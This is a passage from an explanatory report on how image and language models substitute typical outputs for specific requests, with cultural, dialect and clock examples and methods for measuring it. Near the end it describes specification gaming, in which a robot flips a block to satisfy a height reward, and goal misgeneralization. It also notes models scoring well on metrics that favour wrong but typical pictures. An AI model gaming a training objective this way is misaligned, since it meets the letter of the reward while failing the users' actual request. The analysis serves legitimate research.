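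Leaving insiders out would make the rubrics worse. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write rubrics by itself, its rubric for the braille notetaker included a screen for visual feedback, and its rubric for the snake boat included decorations such as colourful flags. Its rubric for the saree, however, was close to the community's.

### How much detail a model needs

In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) studied 300 items from 64 countries, including foods, clothes, buildings and famous people. They took each item's name, category and country from Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, and gave image models four versions of the request. The shortest gave only the name, such as "jiaozi". The others added the category (dumpling), the country (China) or both.

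If adding to the prompt that jiaozi is a dumpling changes the picture a lot, the model probably did not associate the name with dumplings. For banku, a Ghanaian food that the researchers class as a dumpling, the name alone produced a picture of a bank, and the name with the country produced a picture of a man. With the category added, the model drew something much more like banku, but a Ghanaian rater thought it looked like a generic dumpling.

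The extra detail therefore turned an obvious error into a substitution that most outsiders would miss. More detail doesn't always help even that much. When the prompt included more information, DALL·E 3 got better at depicting a particular Greek amphora, but not a jebena, a kind of Ethiopian pottery.

Rege and colleagues measured the effect of the extra detail by comparing a model's pictures of an item with its pictures of the general category:

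change = 0.5 + similarity(name and category, category alone) − similarity(name alone, category alone)

Each similarity compares two sets of generated pictures, such as those for "jiaozi, a type of dumpling" and those for "a dumpling". A result near 0.5 means adding the category made little difference. For the two newer models that people rated, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, items with larger changes tended to look less like the real thing (the correlations were between −0.31 and −0.37). The older Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed almost no relationship.

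The measure is more informative about individual items than about whole models. With one method of comparing pictures, the averages for five models all fell between 0.56 and 0.57. The measure also can't distinguish a model that draws a plain dumpling for "banku" from one that draws banku accurately, because adding "a type of dumpling" to the prompt changes the pictures little in either case.

Only people can separate those two cases, so the researchers also hired three nationals of each item's country to rate the item on a scale from 1 to 5. The last two columns give average stereotype ratings for items from richer countries (the "Global North") and developing ones (the "Global South").

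| Model | Likely to be found in your country | Likely to be the named item | Similar to real photographs | Stereotyped, North | Stereotyped, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.72 | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.65 | 2.02 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.99 | 2.53 | 2.40 | 1.75 | 1.91 |
| FLUX.1 | 2.81 | 2.25 | 2.16 | 1.86 | 1.82 |

Better general picture quality brought little improvement in accuracy. People would be expected to prefer Stable Diffusion 3.5 to version 1.5 in about 93% of ordinary side-by-side comparisons, but it scored at most about a third of a point higher on these questions. The stereotype ratings are low, and they differ little compared with the spread of individual ratings. With the newer models, the stereotype ratings rose slightly for northern items and fell for southern ones.

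Raters scored pictures higher for belonging to the rater's country than for showing the item in the prompt, as we would expect if models sometimes fall back on well-known images of a country. When asked for a Hardangerbunad, a traditional Norwegian costume, the model produced mountains and fjords. One rater said the picture did not show a bunad but still gave it 5 out of 5 for cultural representativeness, because the landscape was Norwegian. Another rater gave it 1. A test that measures only whether a picture suits a culture can therefore give a high score to a picture of the wrong thing.

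How often an item appeared in the training data predicted accuracy fairly well for food but barely at all for art.

### What a request leaves unsaid

Members of a culture also expect things they would never think to write in a prompt. Many Indians would expect a picture of a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding to include a sacred fire and a priest. *CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) tested such expectations with 983 prompts about greetings, etiquette, religion, family life and holidays in ten countries. Four models produced 3,637 pictures, and three people from the relevant country rated each one.

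The raters gave less than full marks for matching the prompt 44% of the time. About 68% of these lower ratings involved a detail the prompt stated and 49% involved one it only implied, with some involving both. GPT-Image had the highest average score for matching the prompt, at 0.85 out of 1, and FLUX.1 had the lowest, at 0.63. Raters found stereotypes in 10% to 16% of each model's pictures.

In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two thirds of the comments were about details stated in the prompt, while raters in Japan and Iran mostly objected to missing rituals, clothing or settings that were not in the prompt. The models may have learned less about everyday life in Japan and Iran, but it is also possible that the Japanese and Iranian prompts left out more details or that raters there expected more.

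Nayak and colleagues also tried writing the unstated details into the prompt. They took the 20 lowest-scoring prompts in each country and had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand them, for instance by adding typical objects and family members. FLUX.1's average score rose from 7.3 to 8.4, but the evidence is weak because the scores came from an automatic judge whose ratings match people's only loosely. Since they picked the worst cases, a second attempt with the original prompts might also have scored somewhat higher.

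A still shorter prompt may name only an object. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Where Culture Fades*, wrote prompts such as "silver milk jug" in the languages of 15 regions and found that image models often drew a culturally neutral or vaguely English version. The language was the only sign of which culture the user might have in mind, and someone who writes in Turkish may well want an ordinary milk jug, so most of these pictures are defaults rather than substitutions.

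Naming the culture in the prompt improved the results for AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion, two image generators that accept prompts in many languages. When two vision models tried to identify the culture from the picture alone, their accuracy rose from 23% to 44% for AltDiffusion's pictures and from 22% to 36% for PEA-Diffusion's. More than half of the pictures still did not clearly show the culture named in the prompt.

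Shi and colleagues argue that the models contain more information about these cultures than they use. In the part of PEA-Diffusion that processes the prompt, they found a small set of internal features that respond to cultural words. Switching these off cut accuracy on prompts that named a culture from 36% to 8%, while switching off the same number of random features cut it only to 33%. On prompts that didn't name the culture, multiplying the strength of the cultural features by seven raised accuracy from 22% to 34% without retraining.

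This is good evidence that PEA-Diffusion has learned something about how cultures differ, but much weaker evidence of detailed knowledge, because a vision model most easily recognises a culture from its best-known characteristics. The researchers report that turning the features up moved the pictures towards the prototype of each culture. A Turkish jug covered in tulips and crescents might score very well on this test but look absurd to someone in Turkey.

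The boat and the milk jug therefore support different explanations. A model may have learned strong general visual associations with Indian or Turkish culture but apply them only when the prompt mentions the culture. With a rare object, the model may not link the name to anything specific, so it can draw only on its general associations with the culture.

### Imitating a dialect

When a text model replaces a regional dialect with something more typical, it usually writes standard American English. The best-documented case involves older models. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig, Smith and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten varieties of English, using about 50 informal letters or messages by speakers of each.

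They first had GPT-3.5 simply reply to the letters. For each variety, they had chosen ten distinctive features, such as leaving out "a" in Kenyan English phrases like "all I wish you is happy stay". They then compared how many of these features appeared in the letters and in the replies.

| Variety | Features in replies, as a share of those in letters |
|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% |
| Standard British | 72% |
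| Indian | 16% |
| Nigerian | 13% |
| Kenyan | 10% |
| Irish | 4% |
| African American, Scottish, Singaporean | 3% each |
| Jamaican | 2% |

Many of the surviving features were words the model took from the letter, such as *nyama choma*, a Kenyan dish of grilled meat. The British figure makes the model look better than it should, because nearly all the surviving features are also normal in American English. The use of British spelling fell by about 40 percentage points.

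These replies are defaults too, since nobody had told the model to use the writer's dialect, and many people would find it odd if a stranger copied their speech. But native speakers rated replies to the other eight varieties worse than replies to standard English, by 19% for stereotyping, 25% for demeaning content, 15% for condescension and 9% for understanding the letter.

The researchers then told both models to match the style and tone of the letter, which makes the dialect part of the request. GPT-3.5's replies became more stereotyped and showed less understanding of the letters. With the same instruction, GPT-4's replies seemed warmer and friendlier than GPT-3.5's and showed better understanding, but they were 18% more stereotyped.

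This looks like a shift from substitution to caricature, similar to the one in period prose. A model that cannot write a dialect writes standard English instead, while one that can write some of it may overuse the best-known features. The study doesn't prove this, because a reply's content can also be stereotyped. It also had no GPT-4 replies without the instruction to imitate, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4's stereotyping came from that instruction.

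Both models are long out of date, so their scores don't show how a current assistant handles Jamaican or Singaporean English. If models' imitation of dialects has changed in the same way as their imitation of period prose, current models should seldom lapse into standard English when told to use a dialect, and exaggerating the dialect should be the more common error. A new test would need to compare the imitations with genuine letters to catch both errors.

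### Subcultures

There is little direct evidence about subcultures such as music scenes, fan communities and internet aesthetics. The large tests sort culture by country. *CuRe*'s fashion items, for example, are hats, embroidery, jewellery and traditional clothing, so they can't show what a model does when someone asks for the clothes worn at a London goth club in 1982.

The workshops with blind people come closest, because their objects belong to a group not defined by nationality or region. The results were similar to those for the Indian objects, with devices that looked like calculators and canes with the wrong handle. The encyclopedia-like answer about Theosophy, described earlier, also took an outsider's point of view.

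The rest is inference. A common argument in cultural studies is that members of a scene recognise one another by small details of dress, slang or sound, while shops and the press spread only the most visible parts of the style. If that is right, much of the training data labelled with a scene's name will come from outsiders. A picture captioned "goth" might show a Halloween costume as easily as someone at a club, and a model trained on such captions would strongly favour black lace and heavy eyeliner. More pictures would not necessarily help, since many of them would also show the outsiders' version under the right name.

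That would make subcultures a different problem from the snake boat, whose name Stable Diffusion 3 barely recognized. A model may recognize the name of a music subgenre and still produce a more popular neighbouring one. Researchers could test this in the same way as with the drums, by asking members of the scene to name the likely neighbours.

### Who decides what is authentic

Insiders often disagree about the right answer, although all of this assumes that they know it. In the workshops run by Johnson and colleagues, participants disagreed about roughly a third of the pictures (13% for the snake boat and 63% for the Pallanguzhi board). Blind participants disagreed about whether a guide cane should have red reflective tape. GPT-4o's rubric required a red band, although red tape often signals that the user is deaf as well as blind.

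The researchers left the contested points in such disputes out of the rubric. They acknowledge that this risks reproducing the dominant view within a community. It also makes a rubric very like a prototype, since it keeps the features that most people consider essential, so real but untypical examples may fail. Under the boat rubric, rowers should dress alike, typically in a white cloth called a mundu with nothing above the waist, and a strict judge might reject a photograph of a real crew in team shirts. If developers trained models on such a rubric, the models might generate every snake boat to match the description that four workshop participants had agreed on.

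Some of the criteria reflect how a community wants to be seen as well as what is accurate. Braille notetakers come with either an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, and the rubric allows both, but blind participants preferred pictures with the braille keyboard because it draws attention to reading and writing by touch. A community has good reason to care how others see it, but whether a picture matches a request is a separate question.

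One reply to the objection is that a rubric doesn't have to hide disagreement. Johnson and colleagues suggest that future work could bring participants back to discuss contested points, or use measures that allow more than one right answer. A simple version would keep each participant's criteria separate and report:

acceptance = participants whose own criteria the picture meets / all participants

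A cane with red tape might then score 0.6, and anyone using the rubric could see that people were divided. The boat workshop had only four people, so the score could take just five values, and this approach would need larger groups.

Recorded disagreement would still need interpreting, because some of it is noise. In *CuRe*, an American rater called a picture of cowboy hats "pretty accurate" but gave it 1 out of 5, apparently having misread the scale. Other disagreements were real, such as one between two Chinese raters over a picture of Shanghai's Yangpu Bridge. One thought the main tower looked European, while the other found the bridge typical of modern China. A record of disagreement also wouldn't settle who should take part. The Indian workshops were in English, and the researchers recruited through their own social networks.

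The dispute matters most when a request is loose. Someone who asks for "a guide cane" has not specified the tape, so any version that some users recognise could be a fair answer. But if a teacher asks for a cane with red bands to explain what the bands mean, a picture of a plain white cane is a substitution, even if every workshop participant would have approved it.

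## How to measure whether a model kept to a specific request

A model that gets 43% of clocks right could be setting all the others to 10:10 or to various wrong times, and its accuracy would be the same. To measure substitution and find its cause, a tester has to define the expected error as carefully as the right answer.

### A test built from pairs

Each test item pairs a specific request with a similar but more typical one, which the tester writes down before generating any outputs. The tester then runs each of three prompts many times.

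| Prompt | Clock | Letter | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | A clock showing 2:35 | Household news from a Philadelphia Quaker in 1862 | How often the model is right, and what it produces when it is wrong |
| The neighbour alone | A clock showing 10:10 | Household news in an ordinary modern letter | What this model's version of the neighbour looks like |
| The detail left out | A clock | Household news in a letter | How often the model produces the neighbour by default |

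A judge sorts each output from the first prompt into one of four groups: the requested thing, the neighbour, a caricature or some other error. The tester should set the boundaries between the groups beforehand. Cazzaniga, for example, counted a dial as 10:10 if the hour hand pointed between 9.7 and 10.6 and the minute hand between 6 and 14.

One neighbour may not suit every model. When Cazzaniga's prompt gave no time, the older model listed as GPT 1.5 set none of its nine dials to 10:10, while GPT 1 HQ set all nine. A test that looked only for 10:10 could miss the times GPT 1.5 typically shows. Before the main test, the tester can run the third prompt on each model, find its most common output and add that as a second neighbour.

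Caricature is harder to define in advance, but the same trick of leaving out part of the prompt can help. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, studied language models that answer as a particular kind of person. They ran each request as written, then without the person, then without the topic. If a classifier could not tell the answers written as that person from those with no person specified, they could not be caricatures. Otherwise the researchers measured how far the answers leaned towards the person's stock features, using the similarity of each set of answers to a line running from words typical of the topic to words typical of the person:

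exaggeration = (full request − topic alone) / (person alone − topic alone)

A score near 0 means the answers resemble anyone's answers on that topic, and a score near 1 means they resemble what the model writes about that kind of person when given no topic. For instance, when GPT-4 answered as a nonbinary person about computers and electronics, it wrote mainly about identity. A Quaker letter about cooks and peaches that scored near 1 would probably be full of references to the Light within.

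This measure is limited because both ends of its scale come from the model. A high score shows that the answer is close to the model's own stereotype, but only genuine letters can show how much plain speech or piety is too much.

### The share of errors that land on the neighbour

The main result of the paired test is a simple fraction:

neighbour share = outputs showing the neighbour / all outputs that missed the request

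Cazzaniga's counts for the 20 current models on Magnific make it possible to work this out for clocks. The last row covers 18 models.

| Request about the time | Dials | Correct | At 10:10 | Other errors | Neighbour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 540 | 231 | 136 | 173 | 44% |
| Hands described in words | 540 | 250 | 120 | 170 | 41% |
| Words and a drawn dial | 486 | 403 | 23 | 60 | 28% |

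With digits, 43% of the dials were correct and 25% showed 10:10, so 10:10 accounted for 136 of the 309 failures, or 44%.

That figure needs a baseline, because some wrong dials would show 10:10 by accident. The scoring window for 10:10 covers 0.9 of the 12 hours and 8 of the 60 minutes. If the hands of the wrong dials fell at random, the chance of both landing in the window would be:

(0.9 / 12) × (8 / 60) = 0.01

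About three of the 309 failures would then have been at 10:10, instead of 136. The calculation assumes that the two hands are independent, which they are not on a working clock. The assumption makes little difference here, because if every wrong dial showed a real time chosen at random, about 1.1% of them would fall within the window, which covers about 8 of the 720 minutes in a 12-hour cycle.

Random hands are still an easy baseline to beat. A stricter comparison is with the prompt that gave no time, where 74% of dials stood at 10:10. If the models had produced their failures as though the time were missing from the prompt, the neighbour share should have been somewhere near that. It was much lower, which suggests that the digits influenced many of the wrong dials too. In 26 of them the model had put the two hands in the right places but swapped them. (The comparison is rough, because the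 models that fail most often are not always those with the strongest default.)

The substitutions were also spread unevenly across models, which the average does not show. MAI Image 2.5, Flux.2 Pro and Flux.2 Max set every dial to 10:10, accounting for 81 of the 136. For the other 17 models, the neighbour share was 55 out of 228, or 24%. This is still more than twenty times the chance rate, but most of these models' errors were something other than 10:10. A tester should therefore report the share for each model as well as the average.

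Güzelant and colleagues checked this with more pictures and a wider range of requested times. For all four models they list, the most common time was 10:10, which appeared on 26% of clocks from Flux.1, 34% from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 47% from Gemini Nano Banana and 48% from Flux.2. These are shares of all the clocks, not just the errors, so they are more comparable to Cazzaniga's 25% than to the 44%.

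The right baseline for the share of errors that match the typical answer depends on how many wrong answers are possible. When Alzahrani and colleagues gave models four possible counts for an altered animal or object, 77% of the errors were the usual count, but a model guessing among the three wrong options would choose it a third of the time. Their open-ended version is more convincing because models could give any number, yet the usual count still made up about 74% of errors. With only two possible answers, as in some of the optical illusions that Vo and colleagues used, every error is the expected answer, so the share is always 100% and can't show whether the model favors that answer.

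### Telling the causes apart

A high neighbour share shows that a model substitutes a more typical answer for the one requested, but all three explanations predict this. Their predictions differ when the tester changes the task.

| Test | Specific thing too rare | Strong prior | Post-training favours the typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between the requested thing and its neighbour | At or below chance | Mostly right | Mostly right |
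| Adding the missing information to the request | Large improvement | Some improvement | Some improvement |
| The same items on the model before post-training | Similar errors | Similar errors | Fewer neighbours |

The first row is a recognition test. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used a more thorough version to separate facts a model has never learned from facts it has learned but cannot retrieve. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original article up to the point where the answer appeared and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. They then removed the article and asked about the fact in two wordings and in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

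GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not reliably recall 25% to 33%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly. The best models had stored rare facts only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. This is evidence against the view that models fail on rare things because they never learned them.

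The definitions exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions. The study's subjects also had their own Wikipedia articles, which makes them far less rare than a local ferry. The researchers did not check whether the wrong answers were more famous bands or clubs, so the study separates knowledge from recall but does not measure substitution.

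A model may encode the correct answer but fail to produce it even in a very large number of attempts. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases where a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong one but did not produce it once in 1,000 samples. A recognition test can detect such knowledge if the wrong option is the typical neighbour rather than something easy to reject. Passing this test is more informative than failing it, because a strong prior can also bias the model's choice towards the neighbour.

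Another approach, used in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), is to give the model only the first token of the answer as a hint and have it produce the rest. Since any opening might change the model's answer, the test also includes wrong openings that are about as probable as the right one and suit the same type of answer. If only the right opening leads to the right answer, most of that answer must have come from the model.

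Adding the missing information, as in the second row of the table, is a less decisive test. A drawing of the dial helps a model that doesn't know where the hands go, but it also makes the request more likely to override the prior. The size of the improvement is therefore hard to interpret without controls, such as a drawing with no hands or an irrelevant extra sentence of the same length.

Only the test in the last row measures the effect of post-training directly, and it works best alongside a recognition test. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) followed the same facts through supervised fine-tuning. The share of trivia questions the model answered correctly in its own words fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while its multiple-choice accuracy barely changed and the first token of the right answer stayed near the top of its predictions. Fine-tuning seems to have made the facts harder to produce without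 erasing them. Some of the drop could come from changes in phrasing, because scoring required an exact match. The training used example answers instead of human preferences, so the result supports a role for post-training but doesn't show that typicality bias in particular was responsible.

A pretrained model may not treat a request as an instruction, which would make the comparison unfair. The tester can avoid this by having both versions continue the beginning of a document, such as a heading with a Philadelphia address and a date in 1862.

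### Why common scores mislead

Developers often measure fidelity with an image-text alignment score, which a model calculates from how well a picture matches a prompt. A picture of a clock at 10:10 matches the prompt "a photograph of a clock showing 2:35" in everything except the time. The time is what makes the request specific, but it may contribute little to the score.

In *Culture in Action*, Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025) measured how misleading such scores can be for pictures of particular cultures. They had six image models depict 576 activities, such as greetings, dances and meals, in 16 countries. People from 11 of those countries then rated how well a sample of the pictures showed the activity in their own country. One activity was an Indonesian hand game, similar to rock-paper-scissors, called "elephant, ant, man". An alignment score was higher for a picture with elephants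 in it than for a correct picture of the game.

The researchers proposed a different measure. Language models first listed what each activity should look like in each country, and a vision model listed what each picture contained. Comparing the lists gave two figures:

alignment = expected features that appear / all expected features

invention = features in the picture that match nothing expected / all features in the picture

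A third figure, exaggeration, measured how much more strongly the country's stereotypes appeared in the generated pictures than in real photographs. The overall score was the average of the three, with the last two reversed:

faithfulness = [alignment + (1 − invention) + (1 − exaggeration)] / 3

The table shows how closely several scores followed people's ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none.

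| Method | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | −0.08 |
| VQAScore | 0.14 |
| PickScore | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, asked to rate the picture | 0.10 |
| InternVL3, asked to rate the picture | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o, asked to rate the picture | 0.48 |
| New measure, using Qwen2.5-VL | 0.42 |
| New measure, using InternVL3 | 0.47 |
| Another person | 0.58 |

None of the alignment scores in the first three rows did better than 0.15. They also tended to rise as pictures became more exaggerated, so a developer who used them to choose between models might pick the one that caricatures most.

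The new measure did much better, apparently mostly because it spells out what the picture should contain. With InternVL3, comparing the two lists of features for alignment alone reached 0.41. Adding the penalty for invention raised this to 0.44, and adding the one for exaggeration raised it to 0.47. GPT-4o did just as well when simply asked for a rating, so the method mainly helps weaker judges.

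The exaggeration figure also depends partly on the kind of score it is meant to replace. Malakouti and colleagues used one alignment score to detect stereotypes and another to choose web photographs for the real-world baseline. If the second score favours stereotyped photographs, the figure will understate how much the model exaggerates.

An average over mixed prompts can also hide which kinds of request a model fails. A picture of "six oval stones" can fail because there are five stones or because they are round, and a single mark does not distinguish the two. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) wrote separate prompts for each of 27 kinds of failure and asked one targeted question about each picture. The best of five open image models succeeded on 51% of prompts overall, but on 93% of those about colours, 7% of those that reversed a normal relation between things, and none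 of those that asked for several objects in exact numbers. Those models are now old, but a newer model's average could hide the same kind of gap.

Typicality can raise a wrong picture's score as well. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) built 45,400 pairs of pictures to test this in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*. In one pair, the prompt is for an animal by a pond with exactly one small branch in the background. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch, and the other shows a cat but gets the branch wrong. Alignment scores, reward models and vision models used as judges often favored the typical but wrong picture, while people were more likely to choose the correct one. The two sets of pictures had nearly identical quality scores, so image quality probably doesn't explain the preference. If a developer trained an image model to raise such a score,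 the model could learn to substitute typical pictures for correct ones even if no human rater preferred them.

### Choosing a judge

A model can be a good judge of objective details. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), an automatic judge agreed with the majority of three people on 348 of 365 (95.3%) pass-or-fail questions about generated pictures. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only described what was in each picture, and a program decided whether that met the request.

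However, a model judge may share the bias it is supposed to detect. On average, the models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested gave the usual count for 39% of the pictures in which the count was unusual. If an image model drew a five-legged dog every time someone asked for one, a judge with that error rate would still report four legs for 39% of the dogs, and the tester would record substitutions that never happened. Using a leading model doesn't necessarily prevent this, since Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right count for only 47.5% of the altered pictures.

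The tester can estimate the judge's errors by showing it pictures with known contents. Let f be the share of correct, unusual pictures that the judge mistakes for the neighbour, and s the share of true neighbours that it identifies. If every picture shows one or the other, then:

true neighbour rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

If f is 0.39 and s is 0.92, the averages from Alzahrani and colleagues, a reported rate of 60% would mean a true rate of about 40%. A real test would have to measure f and s for its own judge and kind of picture, because the bias varies. Cazzaniga's two AI readers judged that GPT 2.5 Sunburst had drawn the right time on every clock, so they cannot have been reading every clock as 10:10.

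The wording of the question can also affect the result. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions because vision models tend to answer yes. Cazzaniga asked where each hand points, which avoids hinting at the expected time. When a judge compares two outputs, it may be better not to offer a tie as an option. In *GenArena* (2026), a model judge called a tie in nearly 40% of cases where people saw a clear winner.

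Using judges from several companies reduces the risk that one favours its own company's models, but does not make their percentages comparable. Three judges in *IGenBench* (2026) ranked ten image models in almost the same order, yet gave Qwen-Image scores of 0.33, 0.45 and 0.51. This especially affects the neighbour share, which is a percentage rather than a rank. Judges also go out of date. *EPIC* (2026) reports that the automatic evaluator of GenEval, an older image test, now rejects some pictures that GPT-5.5 marks as correct.

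People are the better choice when the judgment depends on knowledge that is rarely written down. Someone who races snake boats is a better judge of a snake boat than an art historian, although community members sometimes disagree and a written rubric loses some of what they know. No insider is alive to judge an 1862 letter, so the nearest equivalent is an expert who has read many such letters. Underwood and colleagues found that human readers could tell an authentic passage from an imitation when they saw both, but could not necessarily rate a passage on its own. They therefore had their judge compare answers in pairs. For period style, which neither people nor current language models are trained to judge, they used classifiers. A classifier can be more consistent than a person, but it judges only the property it was trained on, so it may assign a letter to the right date even if the letter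 is a caricature.

Comparing answers with authentic examples is especially useful when a request has many good answers. Requiring a match with Elizabeth Williams's letter would unfairly penalise a faithful letter in Sophia Jones's style. *Chronologic* avoids this by placing a new answer on a scale between wrong answers and authentic ones. Its judge also gets a list of reasons for rejecting an answer and, when neither of the two answers being compared is authentic, an authentic one as a guide.

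The scale works best when some of the wrong answers are nearly right. If the authentic answers always beat the others, the comparisons show which group is better but not by how much. A test of substitution should include both a typical neighbour and a caricature among the wrong answers. These may be equally bad, so a weak answer's rank doesn't show which one it resembles, and the judge still has to classify the failures.

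### How much to test

With only nine pictures per prompt, even a run of complete failures leaves a lot of uncertainty. A model that draws all three clocks correctly 28% of the time would still fail nine times in a row in about one run out of 20. More pictures help slowly, as the formula for the standard error of a percentage shows:

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) / n]

With 30 independent prompts and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 9 points, so the 95% margin is about 18 points either way. The number of prompts matters more than the total number of outputs, because outputs from the same model or prompt tend to fail together. When Cazzaniga treated each combination of model, scene and round as a separate observation, the gain from the drawn dial had a 95% interval of 28 to 45 points. Resampling whole models, to allow for differences between them, widened the interval to 21 to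 54 points.

Repeating a request is most useful for measuring a model's default answer. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to choose at random between equivalent options, 50 times per item. They took the share of choices that went to the most popular option and subtracted the share expected by chance. In the most extreme case, a model chose one option 97% of the time instead of the expected 25%. This measure is biased upward, because some option will usually come out ahead even when the choices are random. With 50 random choices among four options, the most popular one would get about 32% on average. Deciding before the runs which typical answer to count removes that bias.

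Testing only one wording of a request can also make a model look better or worse than it is. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, added nine variants to each of the 541 prompts in IFEval, the test of format instructions. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed all ten versions for only 78.4%. If it had passed each version independently 95.9% of the time, it would have passed all ten for only 66%, so its failures were concentrated on certain prompts.

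Some of the variants added another instruction or changed the requirement, for example from at least 400 words to around 450, so they were not true rewordings. When the researchers only rephrased the prompts, GPT-5 passed the original and three variants for 90.4% of items. This distinction matters in a test of substitution because "2:35" and "twenty-five to three" are the same request, but a clock at 2:40 is a new item, which may be easier or harder for the model. A careful tester would average the results over several rewordings of each request and report how often the model got every version right.

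Finally, a published test item can end up in the training data of later models. A model that has learned to draw 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 might do well on Cazzaniga's test but still draw 10:10 when asked for 2:40. With clocks, the tester can publish the method and draw new times from the 720 available whenever a new model appears. Quaker letters can't be replaced so easily. Underwood and colleagues released only a sample of their questions. They also looked for signs of memorization by checking whether models scored better on books whose obscure names they were better at guessing, and found no relationship. But they consider it too late to create a truly secret test from historical texts, and suggest that researchers who train their own models leave the books used in the test out of the training data.

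## Whether this is a specification failure

A test can show that a model drew a clock at 10:10 instead of 2:35, and perhaps why, without settling who was at fault. The model did nothing wrong if the user wanted 2:35 but asked only for "a clock". If the user did ask for 2:35, the fault lies with the developer's choices or the model's abilities. Only some of these cases are specification failures, in which what someone stated or rewarded differs from what they wanted.

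### Where the fault can lie

The most obvious specification is the user's request. The user may leave out a detail that matters, or choose a word such as "Victorian" that covers more than they mean.

Developers write a specification too when they choose a training objective, the quantity that training increases. The objective might be a score for how well a picture matches its caption, or a prediction of which answer raters will prefer. If the score hardly changes when a clock shows a different time from the one requested, the developer has rewarded something other than what they wanted, however carefully users write their prompts.

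Developers also give models instructions that apply to every request and that users often can't see. They may tell an assistant to write plain modern English, or have a language model expand short prompts before an image generator receives them. This kind of expansion added the carvings to DALL·E 3's prompt for the snake boat.

A model can fail at a perfectly specified task if it lacks the ability to do it, or if it learned a different goal from the one its developer rewarded.

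*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its subject as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block over instead. Substitution rarely games the user's request in this sense, because a clock at 10:10 doesn't satisfy the literal words "a clock showing 2:35". But it can game the training objective, since some automatic metrics give a typical but wrong picture a higher score than an unusual but correct one.

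Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is sound. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so the agent had not been taught to distinguish them.

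Something similar could happen with pictures of clocks. If nearly every clock in the training pictures shows 10:10, a model that ignores the time in the caption does almost as well in training as one that uses it. One could equally blame the developer for choosing pictures that so rarely show other times. The term also fits only if the model could have drawn 2:35, just as the agent could have reached the coin.

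| Where the fault lies | Example with the 1862 Quaker letter | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words | The user asks for "an old letter" | An informed person would also have needed more detail |
| The training objective | The reward model scores a smooth modern letter just as highly | The score doesn't fall when a tester swaps in the modern letter |
| Standing instructions | A hidden instruction calls for plain modern English | Removing the instruction fixes the letter |
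| The model's ability | The model never learned how Philadelphia Quakers wrote | The model can't tell a genuine letter from a modern one |
| A different learned goal | In training, modern style and good answers always went together | The reward does penalise modern style here, and the model can write the letter when prompted differently |

The three explanations for substitution fit this scheme only partly. Rarity in the training data mainly limits the model's ability. Typicality bias is a failure of the training objective, because the developer wanted useful answers but partly rewarded familiar ones. A strong prior is harder to place, because pretraining rewards a model for expecting common things, and the model may have met that objective very well. The failure is then that the developer used this objective as the base for a product that should follow requests, without correcting it enough.

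### The case for a typical reading

Every request leaves something out. Someone who asks for a letter seldom mentions its length or layout, because they expect the writer to choose sensibly. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) connects this with a "principle of least effort" in human conversation, and cites studies of chat logs that found incomplete instructions were common. If most people want the usual thing, a model that supplies it will usually be right and will save them from answering questions.

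Frequent requests to confirm trivial actions could also make users confirm everything automatically, as OpenAI warns in its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. A travel assistant, for instance, might need to warn people about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of them, and the researchers checked the answers from Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini against all 20.

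In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for those that apply in particular circumstances, such as weather warnings. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average.

These results support the typical reading only for common wishes, because Yang and colleagues looked for requirements that many developers would share and dropped those that were too specific. They describe the models as guessing, but a model that always opens with a summary can satisfy a user who wants one without inferring anything about that user. How often models would guess an unusual wish is unknown, though the low figure for weather warnings and similar requirements suggests they may do so rarely.

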